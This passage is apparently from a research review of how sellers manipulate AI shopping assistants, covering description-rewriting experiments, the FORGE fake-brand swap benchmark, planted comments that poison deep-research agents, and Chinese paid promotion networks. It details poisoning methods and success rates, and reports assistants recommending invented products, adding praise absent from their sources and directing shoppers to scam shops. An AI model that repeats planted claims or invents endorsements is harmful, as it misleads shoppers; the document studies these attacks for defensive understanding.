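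With GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of recipe and subject produced a statistically significant gain, all in retail or video games. The largest retail gain was 0.36 places, from adding a short summary at the top of the description. That summary left the product's rank unchanged in 61.0% of cases, improved it in 26.2% and worsened it in 12.8%. Moving the original description to the front of the prompt gained 2.77 places. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, every recipe worsened the average rank of retail products, but moving the description to the front still gained 1.61 places.

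Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) used longer questions and newer models in *E-GEO*. They turned posts from a Reddit forum about durable goods into 13,746 shopping queries and paired each with ten Amazon listings. For 2,000 of the queries, they picked one listing at random and had a language model rewrite it without seeing the query, since a seller can't know what buyers will ask. Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview then ranked the ten listings.

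Most of the styles a marketer might try lowered products' rankings. When GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions, advertising copy moved products down by 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on the ranking model, and an authoritative tone moved them down by up to 1.4. A simple request to optimize the description worked better when a stronger model did the rewriting. Rewrites by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved products up by just under 0.6 places on average. Longer descriptions had no clear advantage over shorter ones.

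The team then had a language model revise the writer's instructions after each batch of queries, based on the average gains on four ranking models. This fixed the bad styles but did not produce large gains. On GPT-5, the advertising instructions went from a loss of 2.02 places to a gain of 0.03, and no optimized set gained more than 0.67 places on any of the five models. The fifteen sets started out very different but ended up with much the same requirements: factual, easily scanned text with the words buyers are likely to use.

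E-GEO probably made overt promotion look weaker than it would be elsewhere, because its prompt instructed the ranking models to mark down descriptions that seemed manipulative and list them as questionable. E-GEO also tested deliberately manipulative styles, such as fake awards, invented testimonials and extreme superlatives, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged most of them. At first, all the ranking models flagged every description in the superlatives style, which lowered products by 4.14 places in GPT-5's rankings. Six rounds of optimization made the text more neutral, which reduced the share flagged to below 8% and turned the loss into a gain of 0.52 places.

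This is evidence that, under such a warning, models favor sober prose. Bagga and colleagues interpret it as evidence that models favor better content over manipulation, but the ranking models could assess only how a claim looked, not whether it was true. The fictitious trial that worked so well for Chu and Hou was also written in sober prose. Three volunteers rated 100 rewrites for faithfulness to the original listing, with an average of 91.1 out of 100, but those rewrites came from the optimized authoritative style, not from the attacks.

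### Why the results differ

The studies differ most in how closely they fitted the text to the test. CORE revised each text using the same model, query and nine rivals as the final ranking. C-SEO Bench applied ready-made rewriting methods without feedback. E-GEO falls in between, since it tuned general instructions over many queries. Sellers could run a loop like CORE's on a public model for questions they expect, but they can't be sure which rivals an assistant will retrieve next month or whether it will still use the same model.

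Starting position also affects the results. In a list of ten, the last product can gain nine places, but one chosen at random can gain only 4.5 on average. The largest average gain in E-GEO's tests of ordinary rewrites was 1.12 places, about a quarter of what was possible. That is still small, but less negligible than it sounds next to 80.3%. But CORE's targets had the worst position in the prompt, and C-SEO Bench found that position had far more effect than wording. CORE's result is more impressive for overcoming that handicap, although the 0% baseline exaggerates the gain.

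The studies also differ in whether the promotional text had to be true. Bagga and colleagues told their ordinary rewriters to stick to the facts, while CORE's review-style text described invented purchases, and Chu and Hou made up clinical trials. A seller who is willing to lie has more reasons to choose from, which probably explains part of the gap between the strong and weak results.

All these experiments gave the model a fixed set of candidates, so even the weak effects depend on the assistant having already found the page. Chu and Hou tested the retrieval step with a small system that selected the listings closest in meaning to the query. The authority text hardly changed a listing's similarity score (0.474, against 0.471 for neutral descriptions). When the system passed only five of ten products to the models, it included the brand with authority text 52.2% of the time, no more often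 than an invented brand with neutral text. When it passed all ten, the models chose the brand with authority text 81% of the time. Commercial search is more elaborate, but text that persuades a model does not necessarily help the page get retrieved.

### When rivals use the same text

Competitors can copy a seller's successful description. In C-SEO Bench, the average gain for each seller shrank steadily as more of the ten sellers used the same method, and it approached zero when all of them did, mostly because ten products can't all move up in one list. The decline before that point means that early users gain at the expense of others and then lose their lead.

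Chu and Hou's third experiment was similar. The model recommended one product from ten skincare brands, one real and nine invented, all with identical specifications. Chu and Hou kept the real brand's description neutral and added the moderate authority text to a growing number of the invented brands' descriptions.

| Invented brands with authority text | Real brand's share of recommendations | Share for each brand with authority text |
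|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

The invented brands' combined share fell from 80.2% to 6.2% as more of them used the text, so they were not just dividing the same gains among more sellers. The claim no longer distinguished any of them, and the models went back to the familiar name. With three brands using the text, the real brand already got 71.9% of recommendations from both Claude and Gemini, but only 21.9% from GPT-4o mini. With nine, it got 99.4% from Claude, 96.2% from GPT-4o mini and 84.9% from Gemini.

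Invented brands that kept their neutral descriptions received none of the 1,414 recommendations in trials where at least one rival had the authority text. Chu and Hou conclude that a brand which opts out becomes invisible, and call the contest a prisoner's dilemma. Their baseline doesn't support this, because the real brand got every recommendation before anyone adopted the text, so the invented brands had none to lose. Universal adoption also raised the nine invented brands' combined share from 0% to 6.2%, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would leave them worse off than universal restraint. Only the real brand lost recommendations, and it lost the most when just one rival used the text.

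In an actual market, the established brand could make similar claims, and it might well have real trials and dermatologists to cite. Chu and Hou did not test such a response.

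## Invented products in the pages an assistant retrieves

A product listing shows who wrote it, but a vacuum maker can also plant praise for its products in forum threads, question-and-answer sites and blog reviews, where it looks like independent opinion. Web-content pollution means publishing such ordinary-looking pages to promote a product, with no instructions to the model and no odd wording. A Chinese consumer-rights broadcast showed in March 2026 that firms already sell this as a service.

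The cleanest way to test the effect is to promote a product that doesn't exist, because no real quality can then explain the assistant's recommendation. A real vacuum promoted as quiet may actually be quiet, and the assistant may be right to recommend it.

### Swapping in a fake brand

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, ran this test with FORGE, a benchmark released in June 2026. They wrote shopping requests in Chinese for 225 types of product, such as screen protectors or barbecue restaurants, with 15 types in each of 15 categories. A typical request asked for the five screen protectors most worth buying. In April 2026 they ran each request through a web search and kept the first ten pages that passed a quality check. Every model read the same ten pages for each request, so differences between models can't come from different search results.

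Luo and Chen next identified the leading brand on each page, the one that stood out most in the title and search summary. Software proposed candidates and a human reviewer made the final choice. The main test was a counterfactual swap, in which they changed only the brand name. They replaced the leading brand on each of the top three pages with the same invented one and left the rest of the text, the web addresses and the page order alone. For example, praise for a real phone became praise for the "Lange phone".

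They then counted how often the fake brand turned up in the answers:

fooled rate = |F| / (|M| · |P|)

Twelve models each gave one final answer for each of 225 products, for a total of 2,700 answers. The fake brand's name appeared in 1,154 of them, or 42.7%.

Counting names could mislead if a fake name appeared by coincidence, which is a real risk because most of the names are only two Chinese characters long. As a control, Luo and Chen gave the models the original pages, and none of 275 answers contained a fake name. When the models answered without any pages, 5 of 1,680 answers contained one, all through chance overlaps such as a nickname for a real backpack. Counting could also mislead if a name appeared in a warning, but 99.0% of the fooled answers included the fake product in the numbered list of recommendations, and only ten had a word typical of warnings near its name. Luo and Chen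 read eight of those ten, and all were favourable, including one that recommended a bike light for its "warning function".

### How often the fakes got through

The table shows the percentage of answers that recommended the fake brand. The first two columns come from the main test, and the last two come from a smaller test with 75 products per model. In the smaller test, Luo and Chen either inserted a promotional paragraph into each of the top three pages or replaced each page's text with a machine-written review.

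| Model | Brand swapped | Brand swapped, fake in first place | Paragraph inserted | Whole page rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 | 5 | 9 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.9 | 11 | 0 | 69 |
| o4-mini | 28.4 | 16 | 3 | 76 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.1 | 16 | 7 | 73 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36.9 | 17 | 11 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4 | 21 | 68 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8 | 22 | 13 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.6 | 32 | 61 | 72 |
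| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8 | 30 | 7 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6 | 25 | 23 | 85 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73.3 | 45 | 44 | 100 |
| Ministral-3R | 73.8 | 53 | 51 | 99 |

Every model recommended invented products at least some of the time, and larger models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended them three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. When an invented product appeared in an answer, it ranked first in 57% of cases and in the top three in 84%.

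The whole-page reviews are closest to what a promoter would publish, and they averaged 78%, compared with 38% for the brand swap on the same products. The main test may therefore understate the danger once a promoter holds the top three results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the exception, recommending fewer fakes from the synthetic reviews than from the swapped pages. Luo and Chen suspect that it filters out text that reads as synthetic. Inserted paragraphs averaged 25%, probably because the real brands stayed on the page, but they worked very well on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. A model's resistance to one kind of pollution is evidently a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

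Resistance in one language also does not reliably carry over to another. Luo and Chen repeated the brand swap in English with ten smartphone, ten skincare and ten San Francisco restaurant requests. Eight of the twelve models stayed within 10 percentage points of their Chinese rates. Gemini 3 Flash, the safest model in Chinese, went from 22% on the matching Chinese categories to 60% in English. These figures are rough because each model gave only 30 English answers, but chance is unlikely to explain a jump that large.

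Altering one page had much less effect than altering three. Luo and Chen tested single-page changes only on the six open-weight models and only for phones, appliances and electronics accessories. When the altered page was the first of the ten, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Ministral-3R each recommended the fake product in 27% of answers, Qwen3.6-27B in 11%, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 9% and the other two Qwen models in 2% each. When the altered page was second to tenth, the rate across all six models was between 1% and 4%, though the two most susceptible models reached 13% and 11% when it was third. Each single-model figure comes from 45 answers, so 2% is one recommendation. These three categories also had the lowest average fooled rates in the main test, so altering one page might have more effect in other categories, such as restaurants.

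The models included the invented product in their answers more often as more pages mentioned it. With three altered pages, the rate ranged from 16% to 64% across the six models, and with all ten altered, it ranged from 44% to 100%. Even with all ten altered, Qwen3.6-27B left the product out more than half the time. It could do so because many pages discuss several brands and only the leading one had been changed.

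In FORGE's search results, 52% of first-ranked pages were user-generated content (UGC), compared with 25% of second-ranked pages and 19% of those ranked fourth to tenth. The first-ranked page, which has the most influence, is therefore also the most likely to be on a site where anyone can write. A newcomer's post wouldn't necessarily rank first, however, because the 52% figure covers only pages that already ranked there.

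### Why restaurants were easier to fake than phones

Average fooled rates ran from 22.8% for phones and computers to 81.7% for dining. Luo and Chen connect this with how well models know the real brands. They asked the six open-weight models for five recommendations per product without any pages, then measured how far each pair of models agreed:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of brands the two models name. If two models each name five vacuum brands and share three, they name seven different brands, so J is 3/7, or about 0.43. Across the 15 categories, average agreement and fooled rate had a correlation of −0.65, so models tended to recommend fewer fakes in categories where they agreed more on the real brands. Luo and Chen conclude that firm knowledge of real brands protects a model against pollution.

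The difference between categories could instead come from the retrieved pages. The ten pages about a phone or computer product had 6.8 different leading brands on average, while the ten about a skincare product had 9.5. In skincare, hardly any real brand led more than one page, but after the swap the fake led three. A model that counted pages would often put the fake first. On four models, the number of different real brands in a category's pages predicted the fooled rate better (correlations of 0.59 to 0.83) than how closely the model's own suggestions matched those of other models (−0.45 to −0.67). Luo and Chen treat the variety of brands as the main driver. Markets with many small brands produce both weak model knowledge and scattered evidence, so separating the two would take a further experiment, such as placing the fake on three pages that had all led with the same real brand.

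It is also debatable whether a fooled answer shows bad reasoning, because the swap gave the fake brand a real product's reviews. A model that has only the ten pages and its memory can't distinguish the Lange phone from a genuine new phone with good coverage. A model could score 0% on FORGE by never recommending a brand absent from its training data, but that would also exclude genuine new brands. The benchmark measures how much a model relies on retrieved pages about an unfamiliar name. Whether that reliance is excessive depends on how many such pages on the real web are fake.

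### Reasoning and invented praise

Luo and Chen found that two open-weight models recommended the fake product more often when they wrote out reasoning before answering. Both models let users switch reasoning off, and the test used the same 225 products with and without it. Qwen3.5-9B recommended the fake in 56.9% of answers with reasoning and 38.7% without. GLM-4.6V-Flash did so in 80.4% with reasoning and 71.6% without. For Qwen3.5-9B, there were 53 products where only the answer with reasoning included the fake and 12 where only the answer without reasoning did.

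The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size is less certain. The runs with reasoning should have matched the two models' main-test results of 45.8% and 73.3%, but they came out higher, and the paper does not explain why. Using the main-test rates as the baseline would shrink the effect to about 7 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 2 for GLM-4.6V-Flash.

A second analysis seems to support the opposite conclusion. Luo and Chen sorted the 1,350 main-test answers from the six open-weight models by what happened to the fake brand.

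| Outcome | Answers | Median length of reasoning, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Fake never mentioned | 340 | 1,312 |
| Fake mentioned but not recommended | 307 | 7,983 |
| Fake recommended | 703 | 1,360 |

Where a model mentioned the fake and then rejected it, it had reasoned about six times as long as in the other cases.

The two results can both be true, because the first compares some reasoning with none, while the second compares short reasoning with long. Luo and Chen's explanation is that a brief look through the pages draws the model towards the fake product, and the model rejects it only after sustained scrutiny. A little reasoning would then be worse than none, and a lot would be better. They also found that an instruction to distrust unfamiliar brands raised the average fooled rate, which fits the idea that a brief look favours the fake.

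The evidence that longer reasoning makes a model harder to fool is weaker. Qwen3.5-9B wrote about five times as much reasoning as GLM-4.6V-Flash, yet turning reasoning on did twice as much harm. Rejecting a brand may also make the reasoning longer, since arguing against a brand takes more words than accepting it, and a longer text has more chances to mention any given brand. The table also pools six models. If the models that tend to write more are harder to fool for some other reason, long reasoning will correlate with resistance even if it contributes nothing. Testing one model on the same pages with different limits on its reasoning would settle much of this.

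Models that recommended an invented product often added their own praise. When asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 described the invented brand Langyu as frequently recommended in technical communities, and DeepSeek V4 Pro called it "the price-performance and reputation king". Neither claim was in the altered pages. Across the benchmark, answers that recommended an invented product contained fewer hedges than other answers and 1.5 to 11 times as many social-proof phrases, depending on the model. A shopper would reasonably take a product's reported popularity on forums as extra evidence, even though no forum had recommended it.

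The models' praise for the fake brand may reflect a general habit of writing recommendations in the style of popular reviews. In the same answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that user communities recommend the real brand Ugreen as cheap and good, and Claude Opus 4.7 praised its top choice, also a real brand, in much the same way. Finding out whether fake brands get more of this praise would require comparing them with the real brands within each answer.

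### Newer models

Some newer models may be less likely to recommend invented companies. Fractl, a digital marketing agency, gave nine models simulated search results with an invented company beside five real competitors, in more than 6,000 controlled runs (*Where AI recommendations actually come from*, 2026). ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports that six of the nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. Claude Fable 5, the newest of the nine, was the only one whose answers consistently described the company as unverifiable and left it out.

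The high rates may be partly due to the short list, because a model that recommends most of six companies will usually include the fake one. Fable 5's answers are more informative because they show that a model can treat the lack of any other trace of a company as a reason for caution, though they don't show how often it would reject a real start-up for the same reason.

### Whether the search returns the polluted page

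FORGE altered pages after the search had returned them, so its fooled rates apply only once a polluted page is in the evidence bundle. They don't measure how often a promoter could get one there.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, supplied much of that missing step in May 2026. A deep-research agent is a search-augmented assistant that runs many searches for one question and writes a long report. The attacker they had in mind doesn't try to get a new page ranked, but adds a comment to a page that searches already return. This works only if the same page keeps coming up, so they measured its recurrence:

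ρ(u) = (questions for which the agent retrieves page u) / (all questions on the topic)

They asked three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics. All three systems used GPT-4o mini and Google results. User-generated content (UGC) made up 17% to 23% of the retrieved pages. For each system, at least ten of the 11 topics had a UGC page that came up for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different product-comparison questions.

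For each system and topic, Zhang and colleagues picked the page of user-generated content that had come up most often. They reran the questions with a program between the agent and the search service. Whenever the search returned the chosen page, the program added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the page's search summary. In one case, it added a sentence recommending Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant that doesn't exist, to the summary of a Reddit thread about food in Austin. Co-STORM's report then called the restaurant highly recommended and cited the thread.

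The chance that a report names the invented entity is the chance that the search returns the page, times the chance that the report names the entity once it has:

Pr(M) = Pr(E) · Pr(M | E)

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered page, Pr(E) | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report named the fake, given that it did, Pr(M \| E) | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Report named the fake, all runs, Pr(M) | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

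According to the abstract, 38% to 51% of reports cite the planted text, but that range is for the middle row of the detailed results. Adding the text to three pages instead of one raised the bottom-row figure, which is the one that matters to a promoter, to between 33% and 46%.

Results for shopping questions varied by topic. When the search returned the altered page, reports on antivirus software named the invented product 20% to 60% of the time, depending on the system, while reports that compared products named it only 14% of the time on Co-STORM and 18% on STORM. Those percentages represent only a few reports on each system. Some comparison questions asked about two specific products, such as the Roomba i3 and the Dyson V15, which left little room for a third. Pages on weight-loss supplements rarely recurred, so the attack had no good target on that topic.

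In a larger test with 460 supplement questions from Reddit posts, which were more varied than those in the main test, the search returned altered text for 21.5% of questions and Co-STORM named an invented compound in 10%. The 10% rate is lower than in the main test almost entirely because the search returned altered text less often. When it did, the report named the compound 46.5% of the time, close to the corresponding rate in the main test. A promoter therefore has far better odds if they can find a page that many buyers' questions lead to than if the questions lead to different pages.

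These rates still depend on assumptions that favour the attacker. The team chose its target pages from the agents' own search records, which an outsider could only approximate by searching Google. In the main test, it also put the new words straight into the search summary, although a real search engine selects which part of a thread to show. A second test avoided this problem by adding about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, on up to three pages per topic. The planted text made up at most 4% of what the agents read, yet the fake product still appeared in reports from 18% to 31% of all runs. Neither test accounted for moderators, who might delete the comment before a search engine indexed it.

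The team counted commercial systems' citations but did not attack the systems, because that would have required posting false claims on the live web. User-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's (three of 748). OpenAI's system would be a poor target for this attack if it also reads little user-generated content, but the citation count can't confirm that it does, because a page can influence a report without being cited.

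Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, put an invented brand on the live web. Its article *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* reports that Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode repeated false details from a planted article on Medium, a self-publishing site, over the brand's official FAQ. So commercial assistants do pick up planted pages. But the questions were about the brand itself, and the web had little else about it, whereas a planted page about quiet vacuums would compete with thousands of others. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* reports a critic's objection that the brand had no outside validation, which left the assistants little reason to treat its FAQ as the authority.

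### Risky shops in live answers

Assistants in everyday use sometimes send shoppers to fake businesses. In September 2026 Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, whether the brands ship abroad and what their regional websites are. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. In the answers with a risky site, the assistants recommended it in 57%, showed it without comment in 34% and warned against it in 9%.

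Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that about 9% of 6,795 answers included a risky site. Of those, 57% recommended the site, or roughly one in twenty of all answers. In one case, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Podqi sells protection against this problem and wrote the questions itself, so the rate for ordinary shoppers could well be lower. It also counted abandoned web addresses as risky because a scammer could take them over later.

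The test doesn't identify why the risky sites appeared. Some scammers may have planted pages that promote their shops, and TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver had found fake shopping sites in ChatGPT's answers by June. But Antipov also notes that the assistants sometimes made up regional shops for brands that have none, which can happen without polluted data, and an honest page can contain a dead address that nobody has updated. Questions about regional sites and international shipping produced risky addresses in 16% of answers, which would fit any of these explanations. The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% to 7% between Podqi's two rounds of questions, both in September, but without knowing the cause, it is hard to say whether the assistants had improved or only the search results had changed.

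## Paid promotion networks and what assistants cite

In FORGE, researchers put an invented brand directly into the pages a model reads, but a real seller has to get pages published and found. Many firms in China will do this for a fee, and the state broadcaster CCTV showed how in its annual consumer-rights gala on 15 March 2026.

For the programme, an industry insider made up a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". According to China Media Project (2026), a research group that follows Chinese media, he used software sold openly online, the Liqing GEO Optimization System, to write and post reviews by made-up customers and experts. A popular chatbot was recommending the tracker within hours, and several were three days later. Caixin Global (2026) puts the number of fake articles at only a little over ten.

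The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that the day after the broadcast, chatbots still recommended the Apollo-9 to some users who asked for smart wristbands, though most chatbots later described it as fictitious. A general question like that is a harder test than asking about an invented brand by name. But this was a staged demonstration, with no count of failed attempts. The later recommendations are also hard to interpret because the news coverage had by then added many more pages mentioning the Apollo-9.

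Three-month subscriptions to such services cost 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) on Chinese shopping sites. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a top-three place on any AI platform. The founder of one GEO firm said that businesses all hope to use GEO while their rivals abstain. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma that Nestaas and colleagues describe among sellers.

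On 30 April the Cyberspace Administration of China began a four-month campaign against AI misuse. Its targets included disinformation and harm to minors, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). According to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026), the campaign also covered "AI data poisoning", a term Chinese media also use for GEO abuse. By July the authorities had acted against more than 26,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The regulator gave no separate figure for GEO, so the total is little guide to how many promoters the campaign stopped.

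### Tracing a network from two purchased articles

Promotional networks are hard to study because each article looks ordinary and the accounts don't reveal that they work together. For *GEOHUNTER* (November 2026), Tang, Wang and colleagues invented a company, ordered two articles about it from a commercial GEO vendor, and noted which accounts published them. One account was on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, and the other was on the news platform 360kuai.

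Every promotional article has to name its client. The team therefore had GPT-4o mini pick out likely client names from the two accounts' titles, and searched for other accounts that had written about the same clients. They repeated this with each batch of new accounts, and extended the search to Baijiahao, a self-publishing platform run by the search company Baidu. An account counted as part of the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one of three signals:

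- It wrote about at least two of the clients.
- It shared an identical or very similar title about the same client with another account.
- It posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts that did so.

This produced 3,755 network accounts. Tang and colleagues collected the articles of about half of them and excluded genuine news outlets that carried sponsored content. That left 1,985 accounts with 466,357 articles that they classed as paid promotion.

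To check the rule, one person labelled a sample of Bilibili accounts without seeing the signals. The rule had a precision of 92.3% (the share of accepted accounts that belonged to the network) and a recall of 92.3% (the share of network accounts that it accepted). These figures overstate how well the rule separates the two groups, because the sample had 65 network accounts and only seven ordinary ones. The rule accepted 60 of the network accounts, but also five of the ordinary ones. Accepting every account in the sample would have given a precision of 90.3% and a recall of 100%.

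The count of 466,357 articles is also an estimate. Only the two purchased articles are known to be paid for, and 11% of the total name an identified client in the title. Software classified the rest from the title's format or wording, or from the account's history. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles, but much of that agreement could be chance (κ = 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

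The timing of the posts is better evidence of coordination. For the median client on Bilibili, another account also wrote about the client in 61.5% of an account's active weeks. When the team shifted each account's calendar at random, the figure fell to 29.4%. They also found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that repeatedly used the same titles, with a median gap of 32 minutes. Independent writers are unlikely to keep publishing the same headlines half an hour apart, even if a product launch leads them to cover a brand in the same week. The timing doesn't identify who runs the accounts, so several agencies could be behind the network.

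### Articles written for machines to find

The median network account on Bilibili had 9 followers, compared with 913 for the few genuine news outlets that the search turned up. On Baijiahao the median was in the thousands, so a low follower count doesn't identify these accounts on every platform. Many of the accounts have names that suggest a news outlet or an expert, and they mix their promotions with reposted news. The first article was promotional for 68% of the main Bilibili accounts.

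Most of the clients sell ordinary goods and services. Consumer goods made up 36% of the promotions for lesser-known clients, health products 17% and financial services 14%. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam, by contrast, found mostly promotions for gambling, counterfeit goods and the like.

On the main Bilibili accounts, listicles rose from 16% of promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. Most of the increase came from new accounts. Accounts that joined in 2025 published half of that year's promotional articles, and 79% of those were listicles. Among accounts active in both years, the median listicle share rose only from 7% to 10%. Listicle titles resemble what a buyer might type. In 2026, 63% promised a top-ten or similar ranking and 51% included the year. The most reused template, a top ten of anti-wrinkle skincare, appeared 751 times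 on 215 accounts.

The network kept publishing after the March broadcast but changed its titles. Ranking titles fell from 50% of promotions in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. In early September, one bicycle brand's campaign switched within days from rankings to articles that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the brand's "real" standing.

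Tang and colleagues note that this switch coincided with a regulator's bulletin, which they say named malicious GEO marketing. But the text in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) doesn't mention GEO, so the connection is doubtful. Whatever caused the switch, a filter trained on the ranked lists of 2025 would have missed many of the articles of late 2026. The team therefore recommends that platforms look for coordinated accounts instead of relying on detectors that judge one article at a time.

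### What nine assistants cited

In October 2026 Tang and colleagues put nine product and service questions to nine assistants, up to three times each. They modelled the questions, such as a request for a ranking of road-bike brands, on the network's own titles. They then sorted the 1,580 distinct cited pages they could open, using three definitions of a page from the network.

The strict definition counts pages written by a network account, which the team could establish only on the three platforms it had searched. It covers 4.5% of the pages. The extended definition adds copies on other sites, recognised by a matching title or a network account's name in the byline, and covers 7.2%. The broad definition adds every page that mentions the client in question and covers 20%.

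Most of the gap between 4.5% and 20% therefore comes from pages that merely name a client, including genuine reviews and news. The strict and extended figures can leave out copies and undiscovered accounts, but they also wrongly include pages from genuine news outlets and accidental name matches. Removing these errors lowers the figures to 3.9% and 5.8%. None of these percentages applies to shopping questions in general, because the team asked only questions that the network had targeted.

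The table shows the shares for each assistant. The last two columns come from a second test, with 14 other clients and 334 answers, and show how often the answers named the network's client and a leading brand in the same category.

| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad | Client named | Leading brand named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | – | – |
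| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

The percentages imply that Wenxin, Baidu's assistant, cited about 61 of the roughly 71 pages that meet the strict definition, far more than any other assistant. Wenxin drew 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, which Baidu also owns, so a promoter who can post there has a direct way to get into Wenxin's answers. The other assistants, if they cited the network's articles at all, mostly cited copies on other sites. Tang and colleagues write that every assistant cites the network's articles, but for ChatGPT they found only pages that name a client.

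The ChatGPT results also come from old models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which the team ran with search through a developer interface. The Gemini results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rows may therefore not describe what users of the current apps see. Doubao, China's most widely used chatbot, is missing because it blocks access from outside the mainland.

### Whether the articles changed the answers

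In the second test, the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the category leaders in 68%. The clients' rate might have been just as high without the network's articles, even though most of these firms are obscure. Some of them have independent coverage, and a model may know a brand from its training data.

Comparing the clients with category leaders can't settle this, because leaders differ from them in much more than whether they buy articles. Similar small brands that bought no articles would be a better control. Better still, researchers could randomly choose some products from a matched set, publish articles about only those, and ask the same questions before and after. The gap between 52% and 68% is itself uncertain, because it rests on only 14 questions and isn't statistically significant once the analysis accounts for that.

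In the first test, assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited at least one page naming it, and in 15% of other answers. This gap would be expected if the articles led assistants to name the client, but also if assistants chose a brand first and then cited pages about it, or if well-known brands appear in both more pages and more answers.

Clients with more articles did not appear more often, though they might be expected to if the articles were effective. Across the 14 clients, the correlation between articles published and being named was slightly negative (−0.26) and could easily be chance. In a separate test of 40 clients, it was practically zero. The category did matter. Answers named the client at least 79% of the time in five categories and at most 17% of the time in four, including cat food and air conditioners.

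This finding undercuts vendors who sell a high volume of articles as a reliable way into AI answers, but it doesn't prove the articles useless. All 14 clients had published steadily for months, so if a few well-placed pages are enough, the hundreds that follow would make no difference. Firms that assistants tend to ignore may also buy more articles.

The bicycle campaign comes closest to showing influence on assistants' answers. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles naming the client. Many of them describe "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers, with the client as king. Wenxin repeated this ranking in two of three runs. Gemini also repeated it and cited an article from the network, so its answer would pass a check of whether the source supports the claim. Google AI Overviews instead named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial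 promotion.

Such a peculiar phrase is unlikely to have reached the answers by coincidence. But one of the pages Wenxin cited, on a car website outside the mapped network, shared a long passage with a network article. Tang and colleagues couldn't tell which was copied from the other.

The network was less successful at hiding bad news. When the team asked whether a stock-advisory client was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned the client's regulatory penalty, even though some cited network articles in the client's defence. The network was more successful at promoting vendors in its own industry. When the team asked which GEO vendors are good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that advertises through the network.

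### Company rankings and an invented contest

Western companies often publish rankings themselves, without an intermediary. In June 2026 The Atlantic reported on listicles in which companies, including Shopify, ranked their own products first. When an assistant draws on such a list, its answer can obscure who made the ranking.

In early 2026, a BBC reporter showed how little effort it can take to get a false claim into chatbots' answers. In the reporter's account, quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the reporter spent 20 minutes writing an article for a personal website, "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". The article cited a championship that doesn't exist and ranked the reporter first. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots, including Google's Gemini app, were repeating the claim.

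Such speed points to retrieval rather than training, despite Schneier's title. The topic also made the manipulation easy, because nobody else had ranked tech journalists by how many hot dogs they can eat. The fake article had little competition, like the one about Ahrefs's invented brand.

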